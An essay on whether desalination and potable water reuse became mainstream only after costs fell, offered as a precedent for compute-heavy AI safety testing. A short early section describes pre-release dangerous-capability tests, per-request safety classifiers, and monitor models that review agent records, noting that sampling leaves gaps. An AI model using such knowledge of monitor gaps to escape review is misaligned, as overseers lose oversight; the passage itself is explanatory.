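# Desalination and Water Recycling as a Precedent for Costly AI Safety Testing

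## What desalination, water recycling and AI safety testing involve

Desalination removes salt from seawater or brackish (mildly salty) water to make fresh water. Potable reuse treats wastewater until people can drink it. Engineers have known how to do both at city scale for decades, and both usually cost more than taking water from a river. A few countries depend on desalination for nearly all their tap water, while most of the world hardly uses it.

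Companies that build AI face a similar cost. They can test a powerful model at length for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and screen every request to it afterward. Both take computing power that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. It is unclear whether such measures will become common or stay rare, and the history of desalination and water recycling is one precedent that may help answer the question.

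### How the plants work and why they cost more than a river

River water is already fresh, so a utility can let the dirt settle, filter and disinfect the water, and pump it to customers. *Desalination and salt production (liquid salt)*, a chapter by Ambulkar, Campbell and colleagues in the United Nations' Third World Ocean Assessment, puts the electricity for treating water from such conventional sources at about 0.3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre (kWh/m³), or per 1,000 litres. Large modern desalination plants need 2.5 to 4 kWh/m³.

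Thermal desalination evaporates seawater and condenses the vapour, leaving the salt behind. In the most common design, multistage flash distillation, hot seawater runs through a row of chambers, each at a lower pressure than the one before. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, so some of it flashes into steam in every chamber without further heating. As the steam condenses, it releases heat that warms the incoming seawater. Without this reuse of heat the process would be impractical, because evaporating a cubic metre of water takes roughly 2,300 megajoules. *Wired for water*, a 2026 analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the figure for thermal plants at around 250 megajoules, which means the heat is used about nine times. That is still up to ten times what the main rival process uses, and pumping takes another 2 to 4 kWh/m³ of electricity.

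Besides heat, operators of thermal plants pay to pump large volumes of seawater. Only 10 to 20 percent of the seawater entering a plant leaves as fresh water, a share known as the recovery, according to the World Bank's *The Role of Desalination in an Increasingly Water-Scarce World* (2019). An operator therefore pumps in five to ten cubic metres of seawater for each cubic metre of fresh water it sells. Hot brine also corrodes ordinary metal, so builders use titanium and other costly materials in the heat exchangers.

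The alternative, reverse osmosis, needs no boiling. When a membrane that blocks salt separates fresh water from salt water, water flows through it towards the salty side. The pressure driving this flow is called osmotic pressure. Applying a higher pressure to the salty side with a pump reverses the flow, and fresh water comes out through the membrane. The plant has to clean the seawater thoroughly first because membranes clog, and afterwards it adjusts the fresh water's acidity and puts some minerals back. It recovers 30 to 50 percent of the seawater as fresh water and returns the rest to the sea as brine.

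In the World Bank's typical breakdown for a seawater reverse osmosis plant, energy makes up 30 percent of the cost of the water, and repaying the construction money makes up 44 percent. Membranes, chemicals, labour, maintenance and brine disposal account for most of the rest. Even with free electricity, 70 percent of the cost would remain, so energy alone probably doesn't explain the spread of desalination.

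The EU Blue Economy Observatory, a European Commission information service, estimates that desalinated irrigation water costs €0.50 to €2 per cubic metre. European farmers often pay €0.05 to €0.35 for surface water. The Observatory adds that many governments undervalue river and well water, so part of the price difference comes from how they price that water.

A potable reuse plant starts with sewage. *How Recycled Water is Produced*, a diagram from the Los Angeles water utility LADWP, shows that the first steps resemble ordinary wastewater treatment. Screens catch trash and grit, solids settle or float, microbes feed on the organic matter, and the water is filtered and chlorinated. In three advanced steps, microfiltration then removes microorganisms, reverse osmosis removes salts and other very small molecules, and ultraviolet light with hydrogen peroxide breaks up the complex organic compounds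 that remain. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Potable Water Reuse and Drinking Water* distinguishes indirect potable reuse, in which the water passes through a lake, river or aquifer before a drinking water plant treats it again, from direct potable reuse, which skips that passage through the environment.

Wastewater holds far less salt than seawater, so the membranes need less pressure. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, put the energy needed for reclaimed water at about 0.1 to 0.3 kWh/m³ (converted to metric units) beyond what a city must use to treat its sewage anyway, compared with about 3.2 for seawater desalination and as little as 0.03 for ordinary raw water. The range covers reclaimed water in general, much of which goes to lawns and cooling towers. Drinking water from the same source needs substantially more treatment and more safety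 barriers, and it has to pass a public health review that a desalination plant does not face. But a city that recycles to drinking standard can use its existing pipes, which saves the large expense of laying the second network that recycling for irrigation requires.

### How much of the world's water comes from desalination

The World Bank report gives an often-quoted count for 2018 of 18,426 plants in over 150 countries, making 87 million cubic metres a day and supplying over 300 million people. The date is almost certainly wrong, because the International Water Association (IWA)'s *What role for desalination in the new water paradigm* gives the same number of plants and 86.8 million cubic metres a day for 30 June 2015. IDRA's *International Desalination and Reuse Association Releases Latest Statistics on Desalination Market* reports 18,983 plants for the following year. The 300 million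 people do not all depend entirely on desalinated water, since the IWA counts those who rely on it for some or all of their needs.

Newer counts disagree with one another. *Desalination and the Middle East* (Khanzada, Al-Juboori and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly twice as much contracted capacity as operating capacity. The Oman Observer's *Oman among key producers as Mideast leads global desalination* (2026) dates the study's contracted figures to the end of 2023. The Water Network's *Desalination technology, by the numbers* cites a 2026 study in the same journal for the number of working plants.

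| Source | Date of count | Plants | Capacity, million m³ a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank and IWA | mid-2015 | 18,426 | 87 |
| IDRA | 2016 | 18,983 | 88.6 |
| Ambulkar and colleagues | 2020 | 16,896 | 97.2 |
| Khanzada and colleagues; plants from The Water Network | about end of 2023 | 17,910 | 69.3 operating, 128 contracted |
| EU Blue Economy Observatory | 2024 | over 22,000 | 135 |
| Trade association, cited by the EU Blue Economy Observatory | 2024 | not given | 91.5 installed, 105 with contracted projects |

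The Observatory calls its 135 million "operating" capacity, but that figure is close to the contracted total of Khanzada and colleagues and probably includes plants that are not running. The totals also include plants that don't use seawater. According to the UN chapter, 61 percent of production comes from seawater, 21 percent from brackish water, and most of the rest from rivers and wastewater.

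The disagreement hardly matters for the world's overall water budget. People withdraw over 4,000 billion cubic metres of fresh water a year, and the IEA puts desalination at under 1 percent of that. The lower operating figure of 69.3 million cubic metres a day comes to about 25 billion a year, or 0.6 percent. Even 135 million a day, with every plant running at full capacity all year, would come to 1.2 percent.

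### What counts as niche and what counts as default

A technology is niche where people use it only when special conditions justify the cost, and it is the default where they use it unless there is a reason not to. A workable convention is to call a technology the default in a place when it provides more than half of the supply or more than half of newly built capacity, or when the law requires it. It is niche when both shares are below a tenth and no law requires it, and many cases fall between the two.

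Desalination supplies a small share of the world's water, but the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait rely on it almost exclusively for municipal water, according to the IEA. Morocco got 25 percent of its drinking water from desalination in 2025 and plans to get 60 percent by 2030. The share is much smaller when farming and other uses are counted. Across the Middle East and North Africa, the region with the most plants, desalination meets only about 3.5 percent of all withdrawals. Farming takes about 70 percent of withdrawals worldwide, and few crops earn enough to pay for desalinated water. The share can also change quickly with the weather. By the Observatory's figures, desalinated water rose from 3 percent of Barcelona's drinking supply in 2021 to 33 percent in the drought of 2024, without any breakthrough in membranes.

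Reverse osmosis has become the default choice for new desalination plants in the Middle East and North Africa, although thermal plants still hold a little under 40 percent of capacity there. The last major new thermal plant in the region opened in Qatar in 2018. The mix of working plants can therefore differ from what is now being built.

American utilities must by law treat tap water to federal standards whatever its source, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Recycled Water for Drinking*. Treatment is a default in a way that desalination is not, because a town may choose its water source but may not skip treatment to save money.

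For AI, the same measurements are the share of leading models that developers test in depth before release, the share of requests that a safety filter screens, and whether the law requires such testing or screening.

### Which AI safety measures consume computing power

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers using huge quantities of text and other data, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the processing work those chips do, measured in operations, chip-hours or money. Running the finished model also takes compute, and companies usually charge for that use by the token, a unit of text that is often a little shorter than an English word.

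Pre-deployment testing measures a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. The cheapest form is a list of questions with known answers. An agent evaluation costs much more, because the model uses tools to work through a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and testers repeat each task many times because results vary between runs. Testers may also retrain a copy of the model to check whether an ability that seems absent is only suppressed. The cost of this testing arises once per model or major update and does not depend on how many customers the model later has.

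The cost of running a safety classifier on every exchange, by contrast, grows with traffic. A classifier is a smaller model or detector that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. The usual measure of this cost is overhead, the extra compute as a percentage of what the system would use without the safeguard. A classifier that uses one unit of compute for every twenty the main model uses has an overhead of 5 percent.

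Developers use monitoring for models that act on their own for long periods. A second model reads the record of what the first one did and flags anything suspicious for a person to check. The cost depends on how long the records are and how capable the monitor is. A developer can reduce it by checking only one record in ten, but will then miss anything suspicious in the other nine.

The cost of testing a model before release resembles the cost of building a water plant, and the compute used by filters and monitors resembles the energy used to produce each cubic metre of water. Many other safety measures, such as a published policy or a limit on who may use a model, need almost no compute, and the history of desalination and water recycling has little bearing on them.

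### The claim to be tested

People commonly say that desalination spread only after engineers made it less expensive and less energy-intensive, and there is some truth to this. Outside the Middle East, nearly all new capacity since 1970 has been reverse osmosis, and the IEA notes that construction picked up only after the process became more efficient and cost-effective. The World Bank also cites lower production costs as one reason for growing interest in desalination. The IWA credits better technology with making desalination affordable for more and more countries, though its page is largely a promotion for SUEZ, which builds desalination plants.

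The same literature contains a second explanation, that need and the ability to pay come first. According to the World Bank, desalination began in a few rich and very dry states, mainly in the Gulf, where cheap energy helped, and it remains more expensive than most alternatives. The United Nations University's *Quenching Humanity’s Freshwater Thirst Creates a Salty Threat* calls it essential in the Middle East and on small islands because they typically lack renewable water. Recycled drinking water faces a further obstacle besides price. An earlier National Academies committee called it "a solution of last resort", to be adopted only after a community had ruled out the other options.

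The claim is that expensive, energy-hungry technologies become routine only where their cost and energy use fall. A single country that made desalination its default while it was still expensive and energy-intensive would refute this, though cheaper plants might still have sped up adoption elsewhere. A place where costs fell but desalination stayed niche would not refute the claim, but it would show that lower costs alone are not enough. For AI, the claim implies that compute-heavy testing will stay rare until compute becomes cheaper or the tests need less of it.

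## How reverse osmosis cut the energy and price of desalinated seawater

The claim that desalination spread because it became cheap depends on it having become cheap, which is largely true of reverse osmosis. The pumps that drive the membranes used about 16 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water in 1970 and about 2 kWh by 2008, and the price of the water fell by more than half. But energy use is now close to the physical minimum, and the price has sometimes gone back up.

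### The least energy that desalination can use

Ordinary seawater holds about 35 grams of salt per litre and has an osmotic pressure of about 27 bar, or 27 times atmospheric pressure. A pump has to apply at least that much pressure before any fresh water crosses the membrane. Pushing a cubic metre of fresh water through at 27 bar takes 0.75 kWh, which is the minimum for a plant that turns only a tiny share of its seawater into fresh water.

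Real plants take 30 to 50 percent. As fresh water leaves, the same salt stays behind in less water, so the osmotic pressure rises. Once a fraction x of the water has gone, the osmotic pressure is roughly π/(1 − x), where π is the starting value of 27 bar. At the halfway point it has doubled to 54 bar. An ideal plant would raise its pumping pressure gradually and stay just above this rising value. Adding up the work for each small portion of water until the plant reaches its recovery r, and dividing by r to get the energy per cubic metre of fresh water, gives:

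minimum energy = (π / r) × ln(1 / (1 − r))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With π at 0.75 kWh/m³ and a recovery of one half, the minimum is 1.04 kWh/m³. Elimelech and Phillip (2011), in *The Future of Seawater Desalination*, calculate 1.06. The simple formula gives a slightly low result because it treats osmotic pressure as proportional to salt concentration. The minimum applies to every method of desalination, including distillation, but AI testing has no comparable fixed minimum.

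To save on equipment, most plants use one high-pressure pump and hold roughly the same pressure along the whole row of membranes instead of raising it gradually. That pressure has to exceed the osmotic pressure of the brine at the far end, where the water is saltiest. The energy per cubic metre of fresh water is then at least π/(1 − r), where π is the osmotic pressure of the incoming seawater and r is the fraction recovered as fresh water. When half is recovered, this comes to 1.5 kWh/m³ (1.56 in Elimelech and Phillip's calculation). That is about half a kilowatt-hour more than with gradually rising pressure, because the fresher water near the inlet is pushed much harder than necessary. The pressure difference across the membranes accounts for more than half of the losses in a representative system (Lienhard, *Entropy Generation Minimization for Energy-Efficient Desalination*, 2018).

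A plant can avoid part of this loss by splitting the work into two stages. The first stage runs at about 38 bar and extracts 29 percent of the seawater. The second takes the remaining brine to 54 bar and extracts another 21 percent of the original volume. The minimum drops to 1.24 kWh/m³ by the same arithmetic, and Elimelech and Phillip put it at 1.28. They doubt that the saving would always pay for the extra equipment. Builders try to minimise the total cost of the water, so they may knowingly choose a design that wastes some energy.

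Saltier water raises all of these figures. The World Bank puts average salinity at 34 grams per kilogram in the Pacific and Atlantic, 42 in the Gulf and 44 in the Red Sea. The table shows the results of the two formulas for ordinary seawater and Red Sea water, assuming perfect pumps and no friction.

| Recovery | Ordinary seawater, ideal minimum (kWh/m³) | Ordinary seawater, one constant pressure | Red Sea, ideal minimum | Red Sea, one constant pressure |
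|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.89 |

A plant can therefore report a lower energy figure for its membranes by extracting less fresh water from each cubic metre of seawater. But it then has to pump in and clean more seawater for the same output, which takes more energy elsewhere in the plant.

### How energy use fell from 16 kWh to about 2

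Penn State's course page *SWRO and Energy Costs* lists the energy use of seawater reverse osmosis as 16 kWh/m³ in 1970, 8 in 1980, 5 in 1990, about 3 in 2000 and about 2 in 2004 and 2008. These figures seem to match a chart in Elimelech and Phillip, which covers only the reverse osmosis stage. Drawing in and cleaning the seawater, treating the fresh water and discharging the brine add more than 1 kWh/m³. The best complete plants used 3 to 4 kWh/m³ in 2011.

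Public money contributed a good deal to the first usable membranes. In 1952 the US Congress passed the Saline Water Conversion Act, and the Office of Saline Water, part of the Department of the Interior, went on to fund desalination research at universities and companies. The researchers it supported included Charles Reid at the University of Florida, who showed in the 1950s that a film of cellulose acetate could hold back salt, but water passed through his film too slowly for practical use. Around 1960 Sidney Loeb and Srinivasa Sourirajan, at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a membrane with a very thin dense layer on a porous backing. The thin layer stopped the salt and let water through much faster than Reid's film had. Elimelech and Phillip call this the first commercially viable membrane for reverse osmosis.

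Cellulose acetate remained the best material until the 1980s, when thin-film composite membranes replaced it. Their salt-blocking layer is made of a plastic called polyamide and is about 100 nanometres thick. The Office of Saline Water had funded early work on these membranes too. By 2011 they held back 99.6 to 99.8 percent of the salt, and nearly all reverse osmosis plants used them. Chlorine attacks polyamide, so operators can't simply add it to the water to stop microbes from growing on the membrane. This is one reason why cleaning the seawater beforehand still takes so much energy.

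Better membranes save energy mainly by letting a plant turn more of the pressurised seawater into fresh water. Early plants pressurised all the incoming seawater and then released the brine, wasting the energy still in it. Pressurising a cubic metre of seawater to 69 bar, a typical modern pressure, takes about 2.2 kWh with a pump that is 85 percent efficient. A plant recovering 14 percent of that seawater would use 16 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water, compared with 8 kWh at 28 percent recovery and 5 kWh at 44 percent. Early plants differed in their pressures and pumps, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that higher recovery could account for most of the fall in energy use up to 1990.

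Higher recovery can't reduce energy use much further. If a plant wastes the energy in its brine, the minimum it needs is π/(r(1 − r)), where π is the seawater's osmotic pressure and r is the fraction recovered as fresh water. This is lowest at half recovery, where ordinary seawater requires 3.0 kWh/m³ even with perfect pumps. The figures of about 2 kWh/m³ from 2004 onward were possible only because plants reused the brine's pressure.

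An energy recovery device captures the pressure of the brine leaving the plant. In the older kind, a turbine, the brine spins a wheel that helps drive the pump. In the newer kind, the pressure exchanger, the brine pushes directly on incoming seawater in the channels of a spinning rotor, so little energy is lost. Lienhard describes a typical layout in which 40 percent of the seawater becomes fresh water, and the main pump pressurises only that much. The other 60 percent goes through the exchanger, where brine at 67 bar raises it to about 64 bar, and a small booster pump supplies the remaining pressure. With the efficiencies Lienhard gives, the system uses about 2.5 kWh/m³, compared with 5.6 if the brine's pressure were not recovered.

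Lienhard writes that all seawater plants now use energy recovery devices. Governments also treat them as strategic equipment. The Saudi Water Authority has announced that the American company Energy Recovery Inc. will set up a factory for them in the kingdom and start production in early 2027. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to establish first ERD manufacturing facility outside US* (2026) describes the factory as the first of its kind outside the United States.

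Penn State credits the fall in energy use largely to membranes, while Elimelech and Phillip call better energy recovery devices crucial. Both can be right for different periods, with membranes accounting for most of the savings before about 1990 and energy recovery for most of them afterward. Larger plants also helped, but mostly by lowering the construction cost per cubic metre.

The World Bank puts multistage flash distillation plants at 9 to 12.5 kWh/m³, with their heat converted to equivalent electricity. Reverse osmosis used 16 kWh/m³ in 1970, so it had no energy advantage then. It had one by about 1980, although the distillation plants of the time were probably less efficient than recent ones.

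Membranes that let water through faster would now save very little energy. According to Elimelech and Phillip, plants already run at only 10 to 20 percent above the osmotic pressure of the brine. They discuss experimental carbon nanotube membranes, which could in theory be four to six times as permeable as existing ones. A plant using them would need less membrane area but almost the same pressure. They recommend working on the other stages instead, above all on membranes that don't foul, so that the seawater needs less cleaning beforehand. Lienhard agrees about permeability but is more hopeful about the reverse osmosis stage itself, where multistage and batch designs could bring the pressure closer to the ideal gradual rise. Some of these designs were already in commercial use for brackish water in 2018.

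### What the recent Saudi records measure

The Saudi Water Authority has announced three energy-use figures that appear to show a very rapid fall: 2.34 kWh/m³ in May 2025, 1.7 in February 2026 and 1.55 at the end of April 2026. Menon, writing for the business news site Zawya, presents them as successive improvements.

The first two figures describe the same plant on the same date. Daleel's *saudi water innovation sets new guinness world records* reports that the fifth phase of the Shuaibah plant used 1.7 kWh/m³ to separate the salt and 2.34 kWh/m³ in total, both documented on 22 April 2025. Guinness World Records' *Lowest energy consumption for a reverse osmosis water separation step* gives the same date. Its title limits the 1.7 to one step, but its text applies the figure to the whole plant. The confusion probably grew in February 2026, when the authority quoted only the lower figure in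 a statement about the plant's output carried by Saudi Gulf Projects (2026). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads world with 16m cubic meters of desalinated water daily* also gives 2.34 overall and 1.7 for separation.

The 1.55 kWh/m³ figure comes from a mobile unit at Yanbu, on the Red Sea. TradeArabia's *Saudi Water Authority sets new Guinness record at Yanbu plant* (2026) and Joseph's *Saudi SWA sets Guinness World Record with mobile desalination plant* both describe it as a reduction from 1.7, which suggests that it also covers only the separation step. Neither article makes this explicit, but the physics supports it. At Shuaibah, everything other than separation took 0.64 kWh/m³. If the Yanbu unit needed as much, a total of 1.55 would leave 0.91 for separation, which is below the physical minimum of 0.94 for Red Sea water of average saltiness, even for a plant that recovers almost no fresh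 water.

If 1.55 covers separation alone, it is possible but very close to the limit. A unit running at one constant pressure could reach it only by recovering less than about 39 percent of the water, and with real pumps the recovery would have to be even lower. Using two stages or less salty water would make it easier to reach.

The unit's capacity is also in doubt. Menon gives 200,000 cubic metres a day and Joseph gives 20,000, both on a site of no more than 3,000 square metres. The smaller number is much more plausible for a mobile unit on less than half a football pitch.

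Earlier records make the progress look slower. Saudi Arabia's state desalination company already held a Guinness record of 2.271 kWh/m³, verified in March 2021, according to the Saudi Gazette (2021). If that figure covered a whole plant, Shuaibah's 2.34 was no improvement. In February 2025 a research facility on Gran Canaria reached 1.794 kWh/m³, according to *DESALRO® 2.0 recognized by Guinness World Records in desalination energy efficiency*, published by Danfoss, which supplied the pumps. The facility uses Atlantic water, which is easier to desalinate than the water available to a commercial plant on the Red Sea.

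The 2.34 figure is the most useful for comparing plants because it covers a complete plant making over 600,000 cubic metres a day from very salty water. The Shuaibah contract had required less than 2.75, and the authority puts conventional plants at 4 to 5. Many existing plants could therefore still save a lot of energy by matching the best ones, which have little room left to improve.

### What the savings did to the price

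In the 1970s, water from seawater reverse osmosis cost around $2.50 per cubic metre. Penn State also gives a breakdown for later years.

| Year | Electricity ($/m³) | Maintenance | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 1992 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 2002 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2010 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Between 1982 and 2002, the total cost of a cubic metre of desalinated seawater fell by 80 cents. Lower electricity costs accounted for half of the fall, and lower construction costs for most of the rest. By 2010 the total had risen slightly because the price of electricity had gone up, though plants were using no more of it per cubic metre.

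The World Bank's typical plant produces water for $0.72 per cubic metre, including $0.22 for energy and $0.32 to repay construction costs. If such a plant uses 3 kWh/m³, it pays about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. In 1970, the membranes needed 16 kWh/m³. At the same electricity price, that energy plus 1 kWh/m³ for the other stages would cost about $1.25 per cubic metre, more than the plant's total cost today.

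By the same calculation, matching Shuaibah's 2.34 kWh would take about 5 cents off the price. Even a plant running at the theoretical minimum, with no energy used to pump in or clean the seawater, would save only about 14 cents, or a fifth of the total. Any further large reduction has to come from construction costs, interest or the price of electricity.

Location also makes a large difference to the price, though often not for physical reasons, so cheaper technology alone doesn't guarantee a cheap plant. In the World Bank's database of more than 50 projects, reverse osmosis water costs $0.98 on average in the Mediterranean, $1.35 in the Gulf and $1.38 on the Red Sea. The Bank estimates that plants are 16 percent more expensive to build and 14 percent more expensive to run in the Gulf than in the Mediterranean, because Gulf water is saltier, warmer and dirtier. Yet the most expensive water,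 at $1.82, comes from plants on the Atlantic and Pacific, which are the least salty. Those plants cost more than three times as much to build per unit of capacity as Mediterranean ones. The Bank attributes the most extreme cases to regulation, special delivery conditions and the way the plants are run.

Costs per cubic metre fall steeply as plants grow towards 100,000 cubic metres a day, then level off. The Bank puts the best size for a single plant at 100,000 to 200,000 cubic metres a day, and new plants of that size produce water for $0.50 to $0.80 per cubic metre.

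### How fast construction costs fell with experience

Economists often describe falling costs with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost per unit drops each time the total capacity ever installed doubles. *Learning Curve for Seawater Reverse Osmosis Desalination Plants* (Caldera and Breyer, 2017) estimates a learning rate of 15 percent for construction cost per unit of capacity, based on 4,237 plants that opened between 1977 and 2015.

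Part of such a fall in cost may come from building bigger plants rather than from learning to build them better. *Unraveling the Historical Economies of Scale and Learning Effects for Desalination Technologies* (Mayor, 2020) separated the two effects. Mayor first estimated how cost rises with size across 7,218 reverse osmosis projects. Doubling a project's size multiplied its total cost by about 1.85, so the cost per unit of capacity fell by only about 7 percent. Mayor then removed this effect from the yearly average costs and plotted what was left against the number of units built. This correction lowered the estimated learning rate from 15 percent to 12 percent. Most of the fall therefore came from experience and better technology, although the sample mixes seawater plants with cheaper brackish-water ones.

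At a learning rate of 15 percent, ten doublings of capacity reduce construction cost to about 20 percent of the original (0.85^10). At 12 percent, they reduce it to 28 percent. Ten doublings increase capacity about a thousandfold, which is possible for a technology that starts from almost nothing. Desalination can't grow that much again, because a thousand times the 87 million cubic metres a day in the World Bank's count would be more than seven times all the fresh water that people now withdraw.

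The learning rate also applies only to construction costs. By the World Bank's figures, one more doubling at 15 percent would lower a price of 72 cents by about 5 cents.

Even the 12 percent rate may be too optimistic, because Mayor fitted it to the years 1975 to 2006, and the steady pattern breaks down after that. Mayor suggests that engineers had already made most of the possible technical improvements, and that costs had come to depend on a more complicated mix of factors. However, cost data are missing for many projects after 2000, which may partly explain the break. Earlier forecasts look generous by comparison. Caldera and Breyer's projection for 2030, an average construction cost of $1,340 to $1,580 per cubic metre of daily capacity, assumes that the 15 percent rate continues. Mayor (2018), in *Multidimensional analysis of nexus technologies I*, projected that reverse osmosis plants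 would become 12 to 33 percent cheaper to build by 2030 and 18 to 66 percent cheaper by 2050, though the 2050 range is too wide to be of much use for planning.

With the effect of size removed, two older thermal methods, multistage flash distillation and multi-effect distillation, had learning rates of 30 and 23 percent. Both improved faster than reverse osmosis but still lost the market to it. Mayor's explanation is that reverse osmosis was cheaper to build from the start, so it didn't need to improve as quickly.

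On a learning curve, costs fall because people keep building plants, and the earliest buyers pay the most. This also complicates the claim that low costs came first and adoption followed. Caldera and Breyer's data show that costs fell as capacity grew, but not how much each drove the other. Public research in the 1950s and 1960s, and purchases by governments with few other sources of water, came before most of the savings, and later buyers elsewhere benefited.

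### Why the price can rise again

Dubai's Hassyan plant shows that a record low price may not last. Developers of such plants compete on the levelised tariff, the constant price per cubic metre that covers all of a plant's costs over its contract. In 2020 the project drew bids of $0.306 and then $0.277, among the lowest ever offered and less than half the typical cost given by the World Bank. Dubai later tendered the project again at a larger size, and the tariff agreed in 2023 was $0.365, which was 32 percent above the lower 2020 bid but still very low by world standards.

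Interest rates and the prices of steel and equipment had risen sharply around the world in those three years, while reverse osmosis had not become any less efficient. It is hard to know from outside how much each increase contributed at Hassyan, and the bidders of 2020 may simply have been too optimistic. But the World Bank's typical plant gives a rough idea of how much interest alone can raise the price of water. Its $0.32 for construction assumes a loan repaid over 25 years at 5 percent. At 8 percent, the same plant would need $0.42 to repay the loan, and its water would cost $0.82 instead of $0.72. That 10-cent increase is twice what the plant would save by cutting its energy use from 3 kWh to Shuaibah's 2.34.

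## The Gulf states and Israel, where desalination became the main supply

The Gulf states came to depend on desalination while it was still expensive and took huge amounts of energy, whereas Israel built its large plants only after reverse osmosis had become much cheaper. Both now get most of their household water from the sea, but only Israel's history fits the claim that costs have to fall before desalination can become a main supply.

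### How the Gulf states could afford thermal plants

Kuwait opened its first major desalination plant in 1953, according to Saif (2026), in *Water Security in the Gulf States*. The news site TRENDS dates Saudi Arabia's modern programme to 1970. These countries had few other options. The Arabian Peninsula has no permanent rivers, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries’ Desalinated Water Supplies?* Water managers generally estimate that a society needs 1,700 cubic metres of renewable fresh water per person each year, including water for farming. Kuwait has 4 cubic metres per person, or about 11 litres a day.

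The table gives CSIS's figures for all six Gulf states.

| State | Renewable fresh water per person per year (m³) | Desalination's share of drinking water | Desalination's share of all water demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 4 | 90% | 42% |
| United Arab Emirates | 15 | 42% | 52% |
| Qatar | 20 | 99% | 77% |
| Bahrain | 75 | over 90% | 68% |
| Saudi Arabia | 75 | 70% | 18% |
| Oman | 296 | 86% | 31% |

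The 42 percent figure for drinking water in the Emirates is probably wrong. It is lower than desalination's share of the country's water for all uses, even though farms are usually the last to get desalinated water. It also conflicts with the IEA's account of near-total dependence and with AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, which puts the share at 60 percent or more in every Gulf state.

Most of these countries desalinated seawater at power stations, which boil water and use the steam to turn a turbine. The steam leaving the turbine is too cool to produce much more electricity, but it is still hot enough to evaporate seawater at low pressure. A combined plant sends this steam to desalination units, which share the power station's seawater intake and outlet. About three-quarters of the desalination plants in the Gulf states are part of such a complex, according to CSIS.

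Sharing steam with a power station saves a great deal of fuel. The 250 megajoules of heat needed to distil a cubic metre of water equal about 69 kWh. A power station that turned 35 percent of that heat into electricity would get 24 kWh from it. But steam that has already passed through most of a turbine could have produced only another 5.6 to 8 kWh, according to the World Bank's figures. Pumps and other equipment add 3.4 to 4.5 kWh, for a total of 9 to 12.5 kWh/m³ for multistage flash distillation. A thermal plant with its own boiler would use far more.

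Even 9 to 12.5 kWh/m³ is expensive at world fuel prices. An oil-fired power station gets roughly 600 kWh from a barrel. At $86 a barrel, the price in July 2026, the fuel for a cubic metre of water is worth $1.29 to $1.79. If a government supplies its own oil at $10 a barrel, the plant pays only 15 to 21 cents for that fuel. The water bill doesn't include the income the country gives up by not exporting the oil.

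The World Bank's cost database suggests that Gulf plants got their energy very cheaply. Running costs average $0.26 per cubic metre for multistage flash plants, nearly all of which are in the Gulf region, and $0.64 for the region's reverse osmosis plants, which use much less energy. Even if the thermal plants had spent the whole 26 cents on energy, they would have paid less than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Governments must have supplied the fuel well below its export value, or the plants charged much of its cost to electricity generation. The Bank also counts what a government is willing to pay for its citizens' water as part of demand, so households didn't have to cover the full cost.

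The total amount of fuel is harder to establish. TRENDS reports that Saudi desalination plants consumed 1.5 million barrels of oil a day by 2010. At 250 megajoules per cubic metre, that much oil could desalinate about 37 million cubic metres a day even without sharing steam, but all six Gulf states together can make only 22.67 million today. The 1.5 million barrels almost certainly include fuel the same plants burned to generate electricity for sale.

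Desalination capacity in the Gulf grew fastest after the oil crises of the 1970s, when much higher oil prices gave the Gulf states the money to build plants. The price rise also made thermal desalination less affordable for countries that imported oil, and the IEA gives high fuel prices as one reason other regions chose reverse osmosis.

### What the Gulf's early start means for the claim

The Gulf's dependence on desalination is much older than the recent shares in the table. CSIS mentions a secret CIA analysis, written more than 40 years ago, that warned of the danger of this dependence. Kuwait's experience showed the danger in 1991, when Iraqi forces deliberately destroyed most of the country's desalination capacity. After the war the authorities could supply households only four days a week, and they brought in water with tanker ships and hundreds of trucks.

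Kuwait therefore depended on desalination by 1991 at the latest, and probably long before. Membrane and thermal plants both still used about 8 kWh or more per cubic metre in 1980, and the World Bank puts the typical cost of desalinated water in the 1980s at $2.50 or more per cubic metre. This refutes the strong form of the claim.

Thermal plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, but the Gulf states bought many of those plants, so they can't have been waiting for the savings. Energy also cost these governments less than it cost anyone else. This supports the weaker claim that a country adopts an expensive technology when it can pay and the alternatives are worse. Kuwait had 11 litres of renewable water per person a day, so it had no real alternative if it wanted a modern city.

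### When and why the Gulf changed to membranes

The fall in energy use does much more to explain why the Gulf later switched from thermal to membrane plants. The region's warm, salty and often dirty seawater causes problems for membranes but has little effect on thermal plants. For a long time, reverse osmosis plants were also too small for the region's needs. Better membranes and cleaning of the seawater before treatment gradually removed these obstacles. The large Gulf and Red Sea membrane plants in the World Bank's database date from 2008 onward, several years after membrane energy use had fallen to about 2 kWh/m³. Thermal plants still made up 53 percent of desalination plants in the Middle East in 2015, but their share has fallen since.

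The price of the water alone gave the Gulf states little reason to switch quickly from thermal plants to membranes. In the World Bank's database, water from multistage flash, a thermal process, averages $1.44 per cubic metre, and water from reverse osmosis in the Gulf averages $1.35, only 6 percent less. The difference is much larger when the fuel is valued at its export price. With oil at $86 a barrel, a membrane plant that uses 4 kWh/m³ burns about 57 cents' worth per cubic metre, less than half as much as a thermal plant.

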